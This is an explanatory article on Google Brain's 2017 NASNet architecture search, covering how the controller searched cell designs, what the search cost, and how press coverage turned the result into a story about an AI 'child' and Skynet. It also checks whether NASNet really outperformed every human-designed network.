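# The 2017 headlines that Google's AI built a superior "child" AI

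## What Google Brain did and how the search worked

In December 2017 ScienceAlert, a science news site, reported that an artificial intelligence at Google had created a "child" better than all its human-made counterparts. Slashdot shared the story under the headline *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans*, and The Independent reported much the same.

The "child" in these stories was NASNet, a program that recognises objects in photographs. Researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, described it in July 2017 in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues). They used an automated search to find part of the program's layout, but not to set the numbers inside it, which is a separate, later step.

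### Architectures and weights

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photo, into an output, such as the label "dog", through layers of arithmetic. A computer stores a colour photo as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer multiplies those numbers by adjustable numbers stored in the network, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

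The stored numbers, called weights, start out random. The training program runs labelled pictures through the network, compares the scores with the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. One pass through all the training pictures is an epoch, and a network usually needs dozens or hundreds of epochs before its accuracy stops rising.

A network's architecture is the set of operations it contains and the way they are connected. The main operation in image networks of the time was convolution, in which a small window of weights called a filter, perhaps three dots by three, slides across the grid and computes a weighted sum at every position. Another common operation, pooling, has no weights and replaces each small patch with its average or largest value. Someone has to decide how big the filters should be, how many each layer gets,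 where to pool, and whether a layer's output should also skip ahead to a later layer. Ordinary training doesn't change the architecture, and a new architecture has no useful weights until someone trains it.

In 2017 people mostly made these decisions by hand. No formula gives the accuracy of an untrained layout, so the dependable way to compare two layouts was to train both. In *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (2017), a post on Google's research blog, Le and Zoph put the number of candidates for a typical ten-layer network at about ten billion, which is far too many to train. Experts relied on experience to guess which few were worth training. GoogleNet, the post's example of a hand-made design, took years of experiment and refinement.

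*Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022), traces the idea of automating neural network design to the late 1980s. The idea drew little attention until Google Brain pursued it with a great deal of computing hardware.

### Three collections of pictures

NASNet's story runs through three public datasets, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

CIFAR-10, the smaller dataset, is described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing.

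ImageNet is a much larger collection, and researchers normally use the name to mean the part of it used in a yearly competition. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) count 1,281,167 training photos and 50,000 validation photos in 1,000 classes. Some of the classes are narrow, including 120 dog breeds in place of the single "dog" class in an older benchmark.

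On COCO, a network has to draw a box around each object in a picture and label the box, whereas on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it only has to name what is in the picture. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 images of everyday scenes containing 2.5 million labelled objects, of 91 types that a four-year-old would recognise.

If researchers compare thousands of designs on the same test images, they will eventually find one that does well by luck. They therefore hold back some of the training images as a validation set, use it to choose between designs, and save the test images for the end. In Google's searches, the validation set was 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

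### The search of 2016

The method behind NASNet comes from Zoph and Le's 2016 paper, *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They started from the observation that a neural network's architecture can be written as a string of symbols. In an example from Le's slides for a talk, *Neural Architecture Search*, the string "3; 7; 1; 2; 36" specifies a layer whose filters are three pixels high and seven wide, move one pixel at a time vertically and two horizontally, and number 36 in all. Another neural network, which Zoph and Le called the controller, can produce such a string one symbol at a time.

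The controller generates a string that describes a neural network, and ordinary software builds that network, which the researchers called a child network. The software trains the child on CIFAR-10 and measures its accuracy on the validation images. That accuracy is the controller's reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program is scored on what it tries and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The controller then generates another string, and the process repeats.

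Each child trained for 50 epochs. Its reward was the cube of its best validation accuracy in the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gaps between high accuracies, so 0.90 and 0.95 become rewards of 0.73 and 0.86. After 12,800 children, Zoph and Le took the best design, tuned its training settings and tested it. Their strongest version, with 40 filters added to each layer, mislabelled 3.65% of the test images. The nearest comparable human design mislabelled 3.74%, and the best human design in their table mislabelled 3.46%.

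Sources disagree on how much computing the search took. Zoph and Le wrote that 800 children trained at once on 800 GPUs, the graphics chips that do the arithmetic of training, but they didn't say for how long. White and colleagues put it at two weeks. An earlier survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), gives three to four weeks, and the NASNet paper, which Zoph and Le co-wrote a year after the search, gives four. With 12,800 children in total, each chip trained 16, which works out to about 42 hours per child over four weeks or 21 over two. Zoph and Le said only that a child can take hours to train, which fits either figure. The four-week figure is more credible because it comes from the people who ran the search. Four weeks on 800 GPUs is 22,400 GPU-days, the equivalent of one chip running for about 61 years.

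### From whole networks to cells

ImageNet has more than twenty times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and its images are far larger. Running the same loop directly on ImageNet would have taken many months, according to *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), the blog post that introduced NASNet to a wider public. (Google had named the project "AutoML" in May 2017.) So the team searched on CIFAR-10 again, but redesigned the search so that the result would carry over to ImageNet.

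To do this, the team had the controller design only a small pattern of operations, called a cell, and fixed in advance how copies of it would be stacked into a network. They chose this approach because successful human designs tend to repeat one pattern many times. The controller designed two kinds of cell. A normal cell outputs a grid of the same height and width as its input, while a reduction cell halves both. Neither design depends on the size of the image or the number of cells in the stack, so the same cells can be used in a small network for tiny images and a big one for large photographs.

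The NASNet controller was itself small: a single-layer LSTM with 100 hidden units. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a type of network that handles sequences and carries a running memory from step to step, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. A cell consists of five blocks, and for every block the controller makes five choices:

1. a first input;
2. a second input;
3. an operation to apply to the first input;
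4. an operation to apply to the second;
5. a way to combine the two results, either adding them or placing them side by side.

Five choices for five blocks in two cells make 50 choices, and those 50 choices are the controller's entire contribution to a design.

The operations come from a list of 13 that the researchers compiled from those common in published networks. Eight are convolutions of various shapes and kinds. Three are max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, and one is average pooling. The last is the identity, which passes its input along unchanged.

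The first block of a normal cell, for example, can take two grids of numbers as inputs, the output of the previous cell (A) and the output of the cell before that (B). If the controller picks, in order, A, B, a 3-by-3 convolution for A, the identity for B, and addition, the block filters A, leaves B unchanged and adds the two grids number by number to make a new grid, C. The second block can use A, B or C, the third can choose from four grids, and the fifth can choose from six. Any grid that no later block uses goes into the cell's output.

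*Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for counting the possible designs. The number of versions of a block is the number of available inputs squared, times the number of operations squared, times the number of ways to combine the results. That is 2² × 13² × 2, or 1,352, for the first block and 6² × 13² × 2, or 12,168, for the fifth. Multiplying the counts for all five blocks gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible cells, and pairing a normal cell with a reduction cell gives about 5 × 10³⁶ designs. Many of these are the same design written in a different order, and published counts vary widely. White and colleagues put the total at 10³⁵, and Liu and colleagues put it at 10²⁸. By any of these counts, the 20,000 designs Google tried were a tiny fraction of the total.

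### How a score changes the next proposal

At each of its 50 steps, the controller assigns a probability to every option and draws one at random using those probabilities. The probability of the whole design is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Early in the search, the options are close to equally likely, so the block in the example has a probability of about 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/13 × 1/13 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,352.

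The software now builds a small network from the two proposed cells, trains it for 20 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and scores it on the other 5,000. Suppose it gets 85% of them right, and that recent children have averaged 80%. The difference, +0.05, scales the adjustment. The basic rule, from Zoph and Le's 2016 paper, is

change in the controller's weights ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P

where R is the child's score, b the moving average of earlier scores and P the probability of the design. The gradient is the direction in which the controller's weights must move to make that design more likely. If R is above b, the weights move that way. A child that scored 78% would give −0.02 and push them the opposite way, with two-fifths of the force.

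If, to use invented sizes, the update raised each of the example block's one-in-two choices from 0.50 to 0.51 and each of its one-in-thirteen choices from 0.077 to 0.080, their product would rise from 0.00074 to 0.00085. The controller would then be about 15% more likely to propose that block again.

The feedback is crude because all 50 choices in a design share the same score. A poor operation in an otherwise good cell becomes more likely to be chosen again, along with the rest. Its probability falls only as it appears in other designs that score badly, which is one reason the method needs so many children. The controller receives only one number from each child and never processes an image.

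Zoph and colleagues updated the controller after every 20 children, or 1,000 times over the search. They replaced the 2016 rule with a later variant, proximal policy optimization, because it was faster and more stable. They also added a small term that rewarded the controller for continuing to try varied designs.

The search stopped after 20,000 child networks. Each had trained for only 20 epochs, compared with 600 for the finished CIFAR-10 networks, so their scores gave only a rough ranking. The researchers then trained each of the 250 best designs until its accuracy levelled off and picked the best one. They named the network built from its cells NASNet-A.

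Liu and colleagues, a group that included several of the same people, cut the list of operations from 13 to eight for their own search because the NASNet search had never used the other five. That search had also never used the option of combining two results by placing them side by side.

### What the search cost

The NASNet paper says the search used 500 GPUs for four days and gives the total as 2,000 "GPU-hours", but it should be 2,000 GPU-days, or 48,000 GPU-hours. Each of the 20,000 child networks therefore averaged 2.4 hours on one GPU, not the six minutes that the paper's total would imply.

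The paper's appendix gives 450 GPUs instead of 500. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) use that number and a duration of three to four days to get 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours, or 1.6 to 2.2 per child. Zoph and Le are among the co-authors, so this is in effect a correction by members of the original project. All these figures come to roughly two GPU-hours per child. The whole search took about an eleventh of the GPU-days of its 2016 predecessor, if that search did run for four weeks.

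The loop spent nearly all of that computing on training each child from scratch, then measured the child's accuracy and discarded its weights. Pham and colleagues avoided most of this waste by having all the children share one set of weights, and their search for a CIFAR-10 design took less than 16 hours on a single GPU. Costs have kept falling. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), language models run the search, and the search for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, cost $37.

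### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The search had produced designs for two small cells, tested on images 32 pixels wide. To build a network for ImageNet, the researchers stacked many copies of both cells, using more reduction cells than before because the images were now 299 or 331 pixels wide. They chose the numbers of copies and filters themselves, and varied both to make a family of networks, from one small enough for a phone to one with more than 80 million weights. The CIFAR-10 version had 3.3 million.

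Then they trained the new network from scratch on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photos, keeping none of the weights from the search. They used 50 machines with one GPU each and a training procedure almost identical to one that Google had developed for an earlier, hand-designed network. Each copy of a cell had the same layout but learned its own weights. The large version of the network matched or narrowly beat the best human designs of the day on ImageNet.

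For COCO, by contrast, the researchers reused weights. They plugged the network already trained on ImageNet into Faster-RCNN, an existing human-designed system for finding objects and drawing boxes around them, then trained the combined system on COCO's everyday scenes.

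## How a research result became a story about an AI child and Skynet

### January to May 2017

The first press coverage of this research was sober and appeared almost a year before the December headlines. On 18 January 2017, MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* described Google Brain's first search along with similar projects at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT and Berkeley. The magazine reported that Google's software had produced image-recognition designs as good as the best human ones. Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who had explored the idea in the 1990s, told it that the method still required too much computing power to take over work from experts.

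Two days later, the technology news site Futurism published *Google's AI is Learning to Make Other AI* (2017). The article opened with AI experts training their own replacements, but its headline was no stronger than the magazine's. Futurism's later articles supplied much of the wording that other outlets used.

The project got its name and a far bigger audience on 17 May, when Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced AutoML at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. MIT Technology Review reported that he offered it as one solution to the shortage of machine-learning experts. According to Analytics India Magazine, he spoke of having "neural nets design better neural nets" so that far more developers could use machine learning.

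On the same day, Le and Zoph published their post on Google's research blog. They wrote, with their own quotation marks around "child", that "a controller neural net can propose a 'child' model architecture". Here "child" meant one of thousands of proposed layouts. Programmers had long used "parent" and "child" for a process and another that it starts, and Zoph and Le had already written of child networks in 2016. In the post, they said the resulting designs were "on par" with those of human experts.

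Some headlines had already gone further by the end of the month. Templeton's article in the online magazine Inverse, *Google Reveals Automatic Machine Learning*, had a headline that continued "A.I. Can Create Itself". The article itself was much calmer. Templeton explained that AutoML tries out many possible networks and scores them, and that for the time being it was suited to simple problems. He wrote that it lacked the theoretical brilliance of Google's top engineers but was attractive because ordinary people can't hire them.

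### October 2017: "replicate itself"

The idea of replication spread in October. On the 16th, The Next Web's *Google's AI can create better machine-learning code than the researchers* (2017) announced that "the robot student has become the self-replicating master" and said that Google had made machines able to replicate their own programming. Two paragraphs later, it added, "This isn't the beginning of Skynet or anything spooky like that". Skynet is the military AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity. The writer brought the comparison into this story by ruling it out, but also promised machines that would "self-update" and wondered what DeepMind might do with the ability to build a better DeepMind.

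Futurism published its own version that week and said in the headline that Google's machine-learning software had learned to replicate itself. By 20 October, MediaPost had repeated that headline in *Google Machine Learning Software Learns To Replicate Itself* (2017), which contains only the headline, two sentences of summary and a link to Futurism.

The article, which ScienceAlert republished, never mentions software replicating itself. It describes software that designs other software, calls the work "plug and chug" and argues that human engineers should act as gatekeepers. None of this supports the headline, but readers who saw only MediaPost's two sentences had no way to know that.

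Both October articles were almost certainly about NASNet, though neither used the name. They reported 82% accuracy at categorising images. For locating several objects in one image, Futurism gave a score of 43% and The Next Web gave 42%, both against 39% for the best human-built system. Google's later announcement of NASNet gave the corresponding figures as 82.7% and 43.1%. The October and December stories therefore covered the same research, which had been online since July. A reader of both could easily have thought that Google's AI had first learned to copy itself and then, six weeks later, produced a child.

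### November and December 2017: the "child"

Google's own announcement, the blog post by Zoph and colleagues, came between the two rounds, on 2 November. Zoph and colleagues wrote that AutoML "was able to find the best layers". They didn't use the word "child" or mention replication or reproduction.

Three days later The New York Times ran Cade Metz's "Building A.I. That Can Build A.I." CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reproduced the opening in its notice of the article, *Building A.I. that can build A.I* (2017). Metz called such machines a dream for researchers and "perhaps a nightmare for highly skilled computer programmers", which is a worry about jobs. He also wrote that the technology might "partly" take humans out of building AI systems.

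Futurism then reported the November result using the word from May. Its article, which ScienceAlert republished at the start of December, was the source of the "child" story that Slashdot passed on to its readers on 3 December. (Whether NASNet did outperform every human-made system is a separate matter.)

The Independent's version makes it easy to see where material from May and November was joined. It quotes the sentence about a "child" model architecture from Google's May post, correctly noting that it dates from May. The next paragraph moves to November and introduces NASNet as "a 'child' AI". Google's researchers had used the word for any candidate that the controller proposed. News reports used it for a single finished product and left out the thousands of discarded candidates.

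After NASNet had been called a child, HotHardware described its birth in *Google Supercomputer Gives Birth To An AI Child Unencumbered By Puny Humans*, which also introduced a supercomputer. That word has some basis, since the search ran on several hundred graphics chips, but the chips did not propose the designs. On 19 December, Messier (2017) combined the family metaphor with a claim about work in *Google Brain AI Can Now Have Children, and Make Your Job Easier*.

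HotHardware also made the most explicit Skynet reference. After remarking that automation could allow the creation of more AI without human input, the article continues, "This is how Skynet begins." This is surely a joke, given the reference to puny humans in the headline. But the next paragraph seriously quotes Elon Musk on AI as a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and cites Stephen Hawking's similar fears, without making clear where the joking stops.

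Alphr's *Google's AI builds its own AI child* handled its joke better. Its headline also called the child "better than anything humans have made", and the article opened with future historians writing from ruined cities, in hiding from their robot masters. It then took this back, saying "it's not actually all that doom and gloom" because the system could only recognise images. IFLScience's *Google's AI Makes Its Own AI Children* (2017) captioned its picture "Don't panic" and explained that the family terms came from Google's post in May. It then suggested that people who can't code might soon have an AI write their climate models for them.

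Some outlets covered the result more soberly. On 4 December, TOP500, a site about supercomputers, described the datasets, the scores and a redesigned search. Tech Monitor wrote of a "child" network but warned that the process was far more laborious than the word "automation" suggests. It also reported that NASNet had only tied with the best unpublished result, a qualification that appears in Google's post but not in ScienceAlert or The Independent.

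### How the articles drew on one another

Much of the December coverage rewrote existing text, and the wording shows which sources the writers had read. Google's post calls ImageNet and COCO "two of the most respected large scale academic datasets in computer vision". The Independent quotes the phrase exactly. ScienceAlert's copy of the Futurism article has "large-scale" and "data sets" instead, and so does Alphr's quotation. Alphr was therefore probably working from Futurism's article or a copy of it, which the figures also suggest.

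| | Google's post, by Zoph and colleagues | Futurism's article, in ScienceAlert | Alphr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | 43.1%, "4% better than the previous, published state-of-the-art" | "4 percent more efficient" | "4% more efficient than man-made devices" |
| Small version | 3.1% better than models of equal size for mobile platforms | beat similarly sized models for mobile platforms by 3.1% | "outperforms mobile platforms by 3.1%" |
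| Material | two collections of still images | "in a video in real-time" | "in a video, in real time" |

By the third column, a comparison between two small programs has become a comparison between a program and phones.

The Week's *Google artificial intelligence creates its own AI 'child'* was one step further removed from the source. It cited Alphr for the "fully-functional AI child" and the Daily Express for much of the rest. It also attributed to Google the claim that NASNet identified objects "in photographs and videos", an error that had entered somewhere between Google and Alphr.

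A worry about bias spread through the same chain of articles. Futurism had asked what would stop a parent AI from passing unwanted biases to its child. Alphr then wrote that an AI might hard-code its learned biases into the next generation, and The Week wrote that AI systems could develop biases and spread them to other machines. The question owes much to the word "child", because NASNet's controller never processed images and so had no biases about their contents to pass on. Futurism had also offered reassurance by mentioning the Partnership on AI, an industry body concerned with responsible development, and later articles exaggerated the group's role. It had no power to allow or forbid anything, but Alphr cited it as an example of "regulatory bodies", and The Week's summary of the Express said it aimed to "only allow AI to be developed if it will benefit humanity".

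Links in the coverage also helped turn the research result into a more dramatic story. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's AI Built Its Own AI That Outperforms Any Made* (2017) is a copy of ScienceAlert's opening paragraphs, posted on 4 December with the links intact. A reader who clicked on "reinforcement learning" for an explanation arrived at Futurism's October article about software that had learned to replicate itself.

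### "4 percent more efficient"

The 43.1% in Google's post is a mean average precision, or mAP, a score for how well a system finds and labels the objects in an image. The previous best published system had scored about 39%, so NASNet led by four percentage points, or roughly a tenth in relative terms. Google's loosely worded "4% better" refers to this gain in accuracy, not to efficiency, which in this field means how much computation a system needs to reach a given accuracy.

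Google did claim better efficiency elsewhere in the post. On ImageNet, the large NASNet matched the accuracy of SENet, a leading human design, with half the computation. Articles in October had already described AutoML's products as more efficient than human ones. Futurism's December article probably applied the word "efficient" to the wrong number.

For finding objects, however, the evidence suggests that NASNet was slower. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, came with a list of ready-made object detectors and their running times. A Japanese programmer copied several of these into *Google AutoMLのNASNetでObjectDetection* (2017), a post about trying out NASNet. The large NASNet detector scored 43% and took 1,833 milliseconds per image, almost three times as long as a detector built on Inception-ResNet, an earlier human design from Google. The Inception-ResNet detector scored 37%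 and took 620 milliseconds.

### "In a video in real-time"

The same running times also contradict the claim about video. At 30 frames per second, a common rate for video, a detector has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. The large NASNet detector takes 1,833 milliseconds, so 54 more frames would go by before it finished one. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 25 metres in that time, yet Futurism went on to suggest that NASNet could help self-driving vehicles react faster.

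TensorFlow also offered a faster version that examined fewer regions of each image. It took 540 milliseconds, 16 times the 33-millisecond limit, and the list had no accuracy score for it. Only one of the seven detectors in the Japanese post met the limit, a small one built on MobileNet, a human-designed network for phones. It scored 21%, less than half of NASNet's result. A better chip would have shortened these times, but the programmer who tried NASNet judged in November 2017 that it was still too slow for real-time recognition.

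Neither dataset contains video. Zoph and colleagues measured the 43.1% on still images from COCO, and the example in Google's blog post is a photograph of people flying kites on a beach. Google had also built a smaller, mobile-optimised detector that needs less computation, but the 43.1% came from the larger one.

Some retellings also misapplied the ImageNet score. IFLScience wrote that NASNet could pick out the person, walking stick, backpack, clouds and Sun in a photo of a mountain climber with 82.7% accuracy. That figure is for giving one correct label to a whole picture. The score for picking out separate objects was 43.1%.

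### Explanations for the hype

In July 2018 Rachel Thomas, a data scientist who taught deep learning to programmers, put much of the blame on Google. Thomas argued that Google is very good at marketing and gains when people believe that success in AI depends on computing power, which it sells and has more of than almost anyone. Thomas said many outsiders, including journalists, find AI intimidating and don't feel able to judge what a famous company tells them, and accused many journalists of repeating Google's hype uncritically. Thomas also warned that putting an academic laboratory inside a business tempts the company to build products around interesting research without checking that anyone needs them.

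Google did have a commercial interest in the research. In January 2018, weeks after the stories about the child, it launched a set of paid machine-learning services under the AutoML name, and the announcement, *Cloud AutoML*, lists the NASNet paper among its references. Thomas, though, objected mainly to a different exaggeration. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, had talked as if hundreds of thousands of developers needed to design new networks, when most of them could adapt a network that somebody else had already trained. That is a fair criticism of how Google's leaders promoted the work, and Pichai's line about neural nets designing better neural nets did give the press the basis for its story.

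It fits the researchers' own writing much less well. In their May post, Le and Zoph claimed parity with human experts and put "child" in quotation marks. The November post dropped the word, named the datasets and disclosed the tie with SENet. Neither post mentions replication, birth or video. On the errors, Thomas's criticism of journalists is the stronger half of the argument, since anyone could have caught them by comparing the December articles with Google's post, which was free to read and about two pages long.

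In *Cutting Through the Hype of AI*, Justin Skycak, who writes about mathematics and AI, attributed the misunderstanding to language. Skycak used as examples the headline "Google Supercomputer Gives Birth To Its Own AI Child" and a picture from the Daily Star, a British tabloid. Skycak wrote that the program that predicts a good layout is loosely analogous to a parent, and the program that uses the layout to a child. Readers who take this analogy literally can draw the wrong conclusions. A pessimist might want to halt AI research before the growing population of AI children threatens humans, while an optimist might demand laws to protect those children from discrimination.

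This explains well why the stories described an AI giving birth. It doesn't explain the phrase "replicate itself", which was never part of the researchers' analogy, or the mistakes about efficiency and video, which are ordinary copying errors. Some of the writers also understood the analogy. IFLScience used "parent" only "in a colloquial sense", and Alphr dropped its talk of robot masters after one paragraph, but both kept the AI children in their headlines.

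## Did NASNet outperform everything designed by humans?

The headline *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans* can mean at least four things: that NASNet beat the networks published before it, that it beat every human design, that it was more accurate for the same amount of computing, or that it was a better AI in general. On ImageNet, NASNet beat all earlier published networks but only tied with the best human design. It needed much less arithmetic than its large rivals, though it ran slower on a phone than some human designs. Its scores don't show whether it was a better AI in general.

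### The tie on ImageNet

The usual ImageNet measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a network's top-ranked label is correct. The large NASNet scored 82.7%, and DPN-131, the best published human design, scored 81.5%. The gap of 1.2 percentage points is about 600 of the 50,000 validation images. Chance in the choice of images would typically move a score by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to explain the gap.

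SENet, a human design, also scored 82.7%. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and Sun, 2017) describes a small component that can be added to existing networks. The component averages each filter's output over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen some outputs and weaken others. SENet is a modified version of ResNeXt, another human design, with this component added.

When Zoph and colleagues disclosed the tie in Google's November post, they called SENet the best "unpublished" result. The word is misleading, because the SENet paper had been on arXiv, an open archive of research papers, since September. NASNet was unpublished in the same sense, as its paper had been on arXiv since July and did not appear at a conference until 2018. SENet then pulled ahead when Hu and colleagues trained it on images 320 pixels wide instead of 224, closer to NASNet's 331. It reached 83.1%,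 classifying about 200 more images correctly than NASNet.

The NASNet paper is inconsistent about whether its model beat every human design. In the results section, Zoph and colleagues wrote that the model was "on par with" SENet. In the conclusion, they wrote that its accuracy "exceeds all human-designed models" in all cases, and two paragraphs later that their designs "approach or exceed" the best results. The claim to exceed all human-designed models may be left over from July, before SENet was online. The abstract compares NASNet with "the best human-invented architectures" and gives only the 1.2-point lead. A journalist who read no further would have had good reason to think that NASNet had beaten them all, so the researchers share the blame for this mistake with the press.

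Google's post was clearer, and some reporters used it. TOP500 reported that NASNet had tied with SENet and that SENet needed more computation, but still claimed in its headline that Google's tool surpassed human experts. Tech Monitor also mentioned the tie, but wrote that NASNet had improved by 1.2% on "its previously published results", as if the earlier results were NASNet's own. The viral articles left out the tie. ScienceAlert wrote that NASNet outperformed "all other computer vision systems", and Alphr shortened this to "all other systems".

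Even without SENet's tie, "all other systems" would have been too strong, because the 82.7% is a record for a single network processing each image once. Competition entries usually combine several networks. Hu and colleagues won the 2017 ImageNet competition with a small group of SENets, whose top five guesses missed the correct label for only 2.25% of the test images, compared with 3.8% of the validation images for NASNet. NASNet was therefore not the most accurate image-recognition system in existence. This doesn't make SENet the better design, because the two sets of images differ and NASNet would probably also have gained from being combined with other networks.

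### Accuracy for the same computing cost

NASNet's best claim to superiority was its efficiency. Researchers often measure a network's computing cost in multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. Zoph and colleagues made networks of several sizes from the same cells and compared them with human designs:

| Size | Network | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
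|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | ShuffleNet (human) | 524 million | 70.9% |
| Phone | NASNet | 564 million | 74.0% |
| Medium | Inception-ResNet-v2 (human) | 13.2 billion | 80.4% |
| Medium | NASNet | 4.9 billion | 80.8% |
| Large | DPN-131 (human) | 32.0 billion | 81.5% |
| Large | SENet (human) | 42.3 billion | 82.7% |
| Large | NASNet | 23.8 billion | 82.7% |

The large NASNet matched SENet with 44% fewer multiply-adds, which Google's post rounded to half. The medium version is more impressive because it slightly beat Google's Inception-ResNet-v2 with little more than a third of the multiply-adds.

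The phone-sized version's 3.1-point lead held up less well. *MnasNet* (2018), by a Google team that included Le and Vasudevan from the NASNet project, lists a ShuffleNet with the same 524 million multiply-adds at 73.7%, which would cut NASNet's lead to 0.3 points. Better training is the most likely reason for ShuffleNet's higher score.

The MnasNet paper also timed the networks on a Pixel phone. NASNet took 183 milliseconds per image and MobileNet, an older and less accurate human design, took 113, although the two need almost the same number of multiply-adds. Counting multiply-adds leaves out the time a chip spends moving numbers in and out of memory, which is probably longer for NASNet because its cells split the work into many small operations. By July 2018, the enlarged version of MobileNetV2, another human design, was both faster and more accurate than NASNet, taking 143 milliseconds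 per image with 74.7% accuracy.

Automated search soon took the lead back. The MnasNet team used the same kind of controller as NASNet's but changed the reward to

accuracy × (time on the phone ÷ target time)^−0.07

With this formula, a design that takes twice as long loses about 5% of its reward. The resulting network scored 75.2% and took 78 milliseconds. NASNet was therefore slow on phones partly because its search had rewarded only accuracy.

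### Finding objects in COCO

On COCO, NASNet scored 43.1 mAP and the best published system, RetinaNet, scored 39.1. But NASNet's images were 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, while RetinaNet's were 800 on the shorter side. When Zoph and colleagues ran NASNet on 800 by 800 images, it scored 40.7. Larger images therefore account for 2.4 points of the four-point lead, and the remaining 1.6 is a fairer measure of NASNet's advantage.

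However, RetinaNet's main advance was a new way of calculating the error during training, which the NASNet detector did not use. Zoph and colleagues suggested that combining the two might raise the score further. A better test of the network itself is to compare it with other networks in the same detection system, Faster-RCNN. A detector built on Inception-ResNet-v2 scored 36.8 on images of 600 by 1,000 pixels. NASNet scored 3.9 points higher on images of 800 by 800, which have only slightly more pixels. The phone-sized NASNet scored 29.6 against ShuffleNet's 24.5 on a separate set of validation images. NASNet was better than the human designs in the paper as a source of features for finding objects, though the large version was slow.

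### How much of the lead came from training

A network's score depends on its training as well as its architecture. On CIFAR-10, the large NASNet beat Shake-Shake, a human design of similar size, only when both were trained with cutout. This technique blanks out a random square in each training picture so that the network can't rely too much on any one part of an object. With cutout, NASNet mislabelled 2.40% of the test images and Shake-Shake mislabelled 2.56%. Without it, Shake-Shake was ahead, with 2.86% against NASNet's 2.97%.

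With cutout, NASNet misclassified 16 fewer of the 10,000 test images than Shake-Shake did, but without it, NASNet misclassified 11 more. Cutout reduced NASNet's errors by 57, several times either margin. Hu and colleagues later added their SENet component to Shake-Shake with cutout and reduced the error rate to 2.12%.

The small NASNet is better evidence for the searched cells. It had only 3.3 million weights and, trained without cutout, mislabelled 3.41% of the images. DenseNet-BC, a human design with 25.6 million weights, mislabelled 3.46%.

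Zoph and colleagues also invented a training technique for NASNet, which they call ScheduledDropPath in the conference version of their paper. It randomly switches off some of the paths through each cell, more often as training goes on. They reported that it significantly improved NASNet's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whereas an existing version with a constant rate did not work well. Some of NASNet's accuracy therefore came from a human idea separate from the search.

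Later studies tried to separate the two effects. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) tested eight architecture-search methods. On CIFAR-10, the best method beat the average design drawn at random from its own search space by 0.69 points, while results from the simplest and most elaborate training procedures differed by more than three points. The study did not test NASNet's search, which took about 2,000 GPU-days, because it covered only methods that took less than four. But most of its detailed tests used a search space that, like NASNet's, consists of small cells stacked in a layout fixed by people.

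*NASTransfer* (2020) confirmed that a set of popular training techniques, including cutout, helped on CIFAR-10, but found that they made results worse on ImageNet. There, a network found by the search method DARTS fell from 72.0% to 69.1%, and one found by another method, NAO, fell from 63.6% to 61.7%. The gap between the two networks was much larger than these drops, so the choice of search method mattered more than the training techniques on ImageNet.

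However, that result applies only to those techniques. In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues, including Zoph and Shlens from the NASNet team, changed only the training of ResNet-200, a human design older than NASNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.2%, half a point short of NASNet. Two small changes to the architecture, one of them the component from SENet, raised it to 83.4%.

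One step in that study, label smoothing, raised accuracy by 1.3 points. It trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. Zoph and colleagues had already used it for NASNet in 2017, so part of ResNet-200's gain came from a method that NASNet's training already included. Bello and colleagues did not retrain NASNet, which would probably have gained from the newer methods as well, so their result doesn't prove that ResNet was the better architecture. But a change in training can produce a gain as large as NASNet's 1.2-point lead over DPN-131, so that lead is weak evidence that the searched architecture was better.

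### What overtook NASNet

Other networks found by automated search soon beat NASNet's record on ImageNet. PNASNet, from a faster search by some of the same researchers, reached 82.9% accuracy, and AmoebaNet-C reached 83.5% with the help of an automated search for better ways to alter the training images. A human-designed ResNeXt reached 85.4% after its developers first trained it on about a billion loosely labelled images.

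The lead alternated between searched and human designs for several years. EfficientNet, which came partly from automated search, reached 88.4% when researchers trained it with 130 million extra unlabelled images. The Vision Transformer, a human design adapted from language models, reached 88.6%, and another human design, NFNet, reached 89.2%. By March 2021 the record was 90.2%, according to Bello and colleagues. All of these later networks used extra training data, so their lead over NASNet does not come from architecture alone. White and colleagues wrote in their 2022 survey that architecture search had outpaced the best human designs on many tasks, including ImageNet. That fairly describes several points in this history, though search did not hold the lead permanently.

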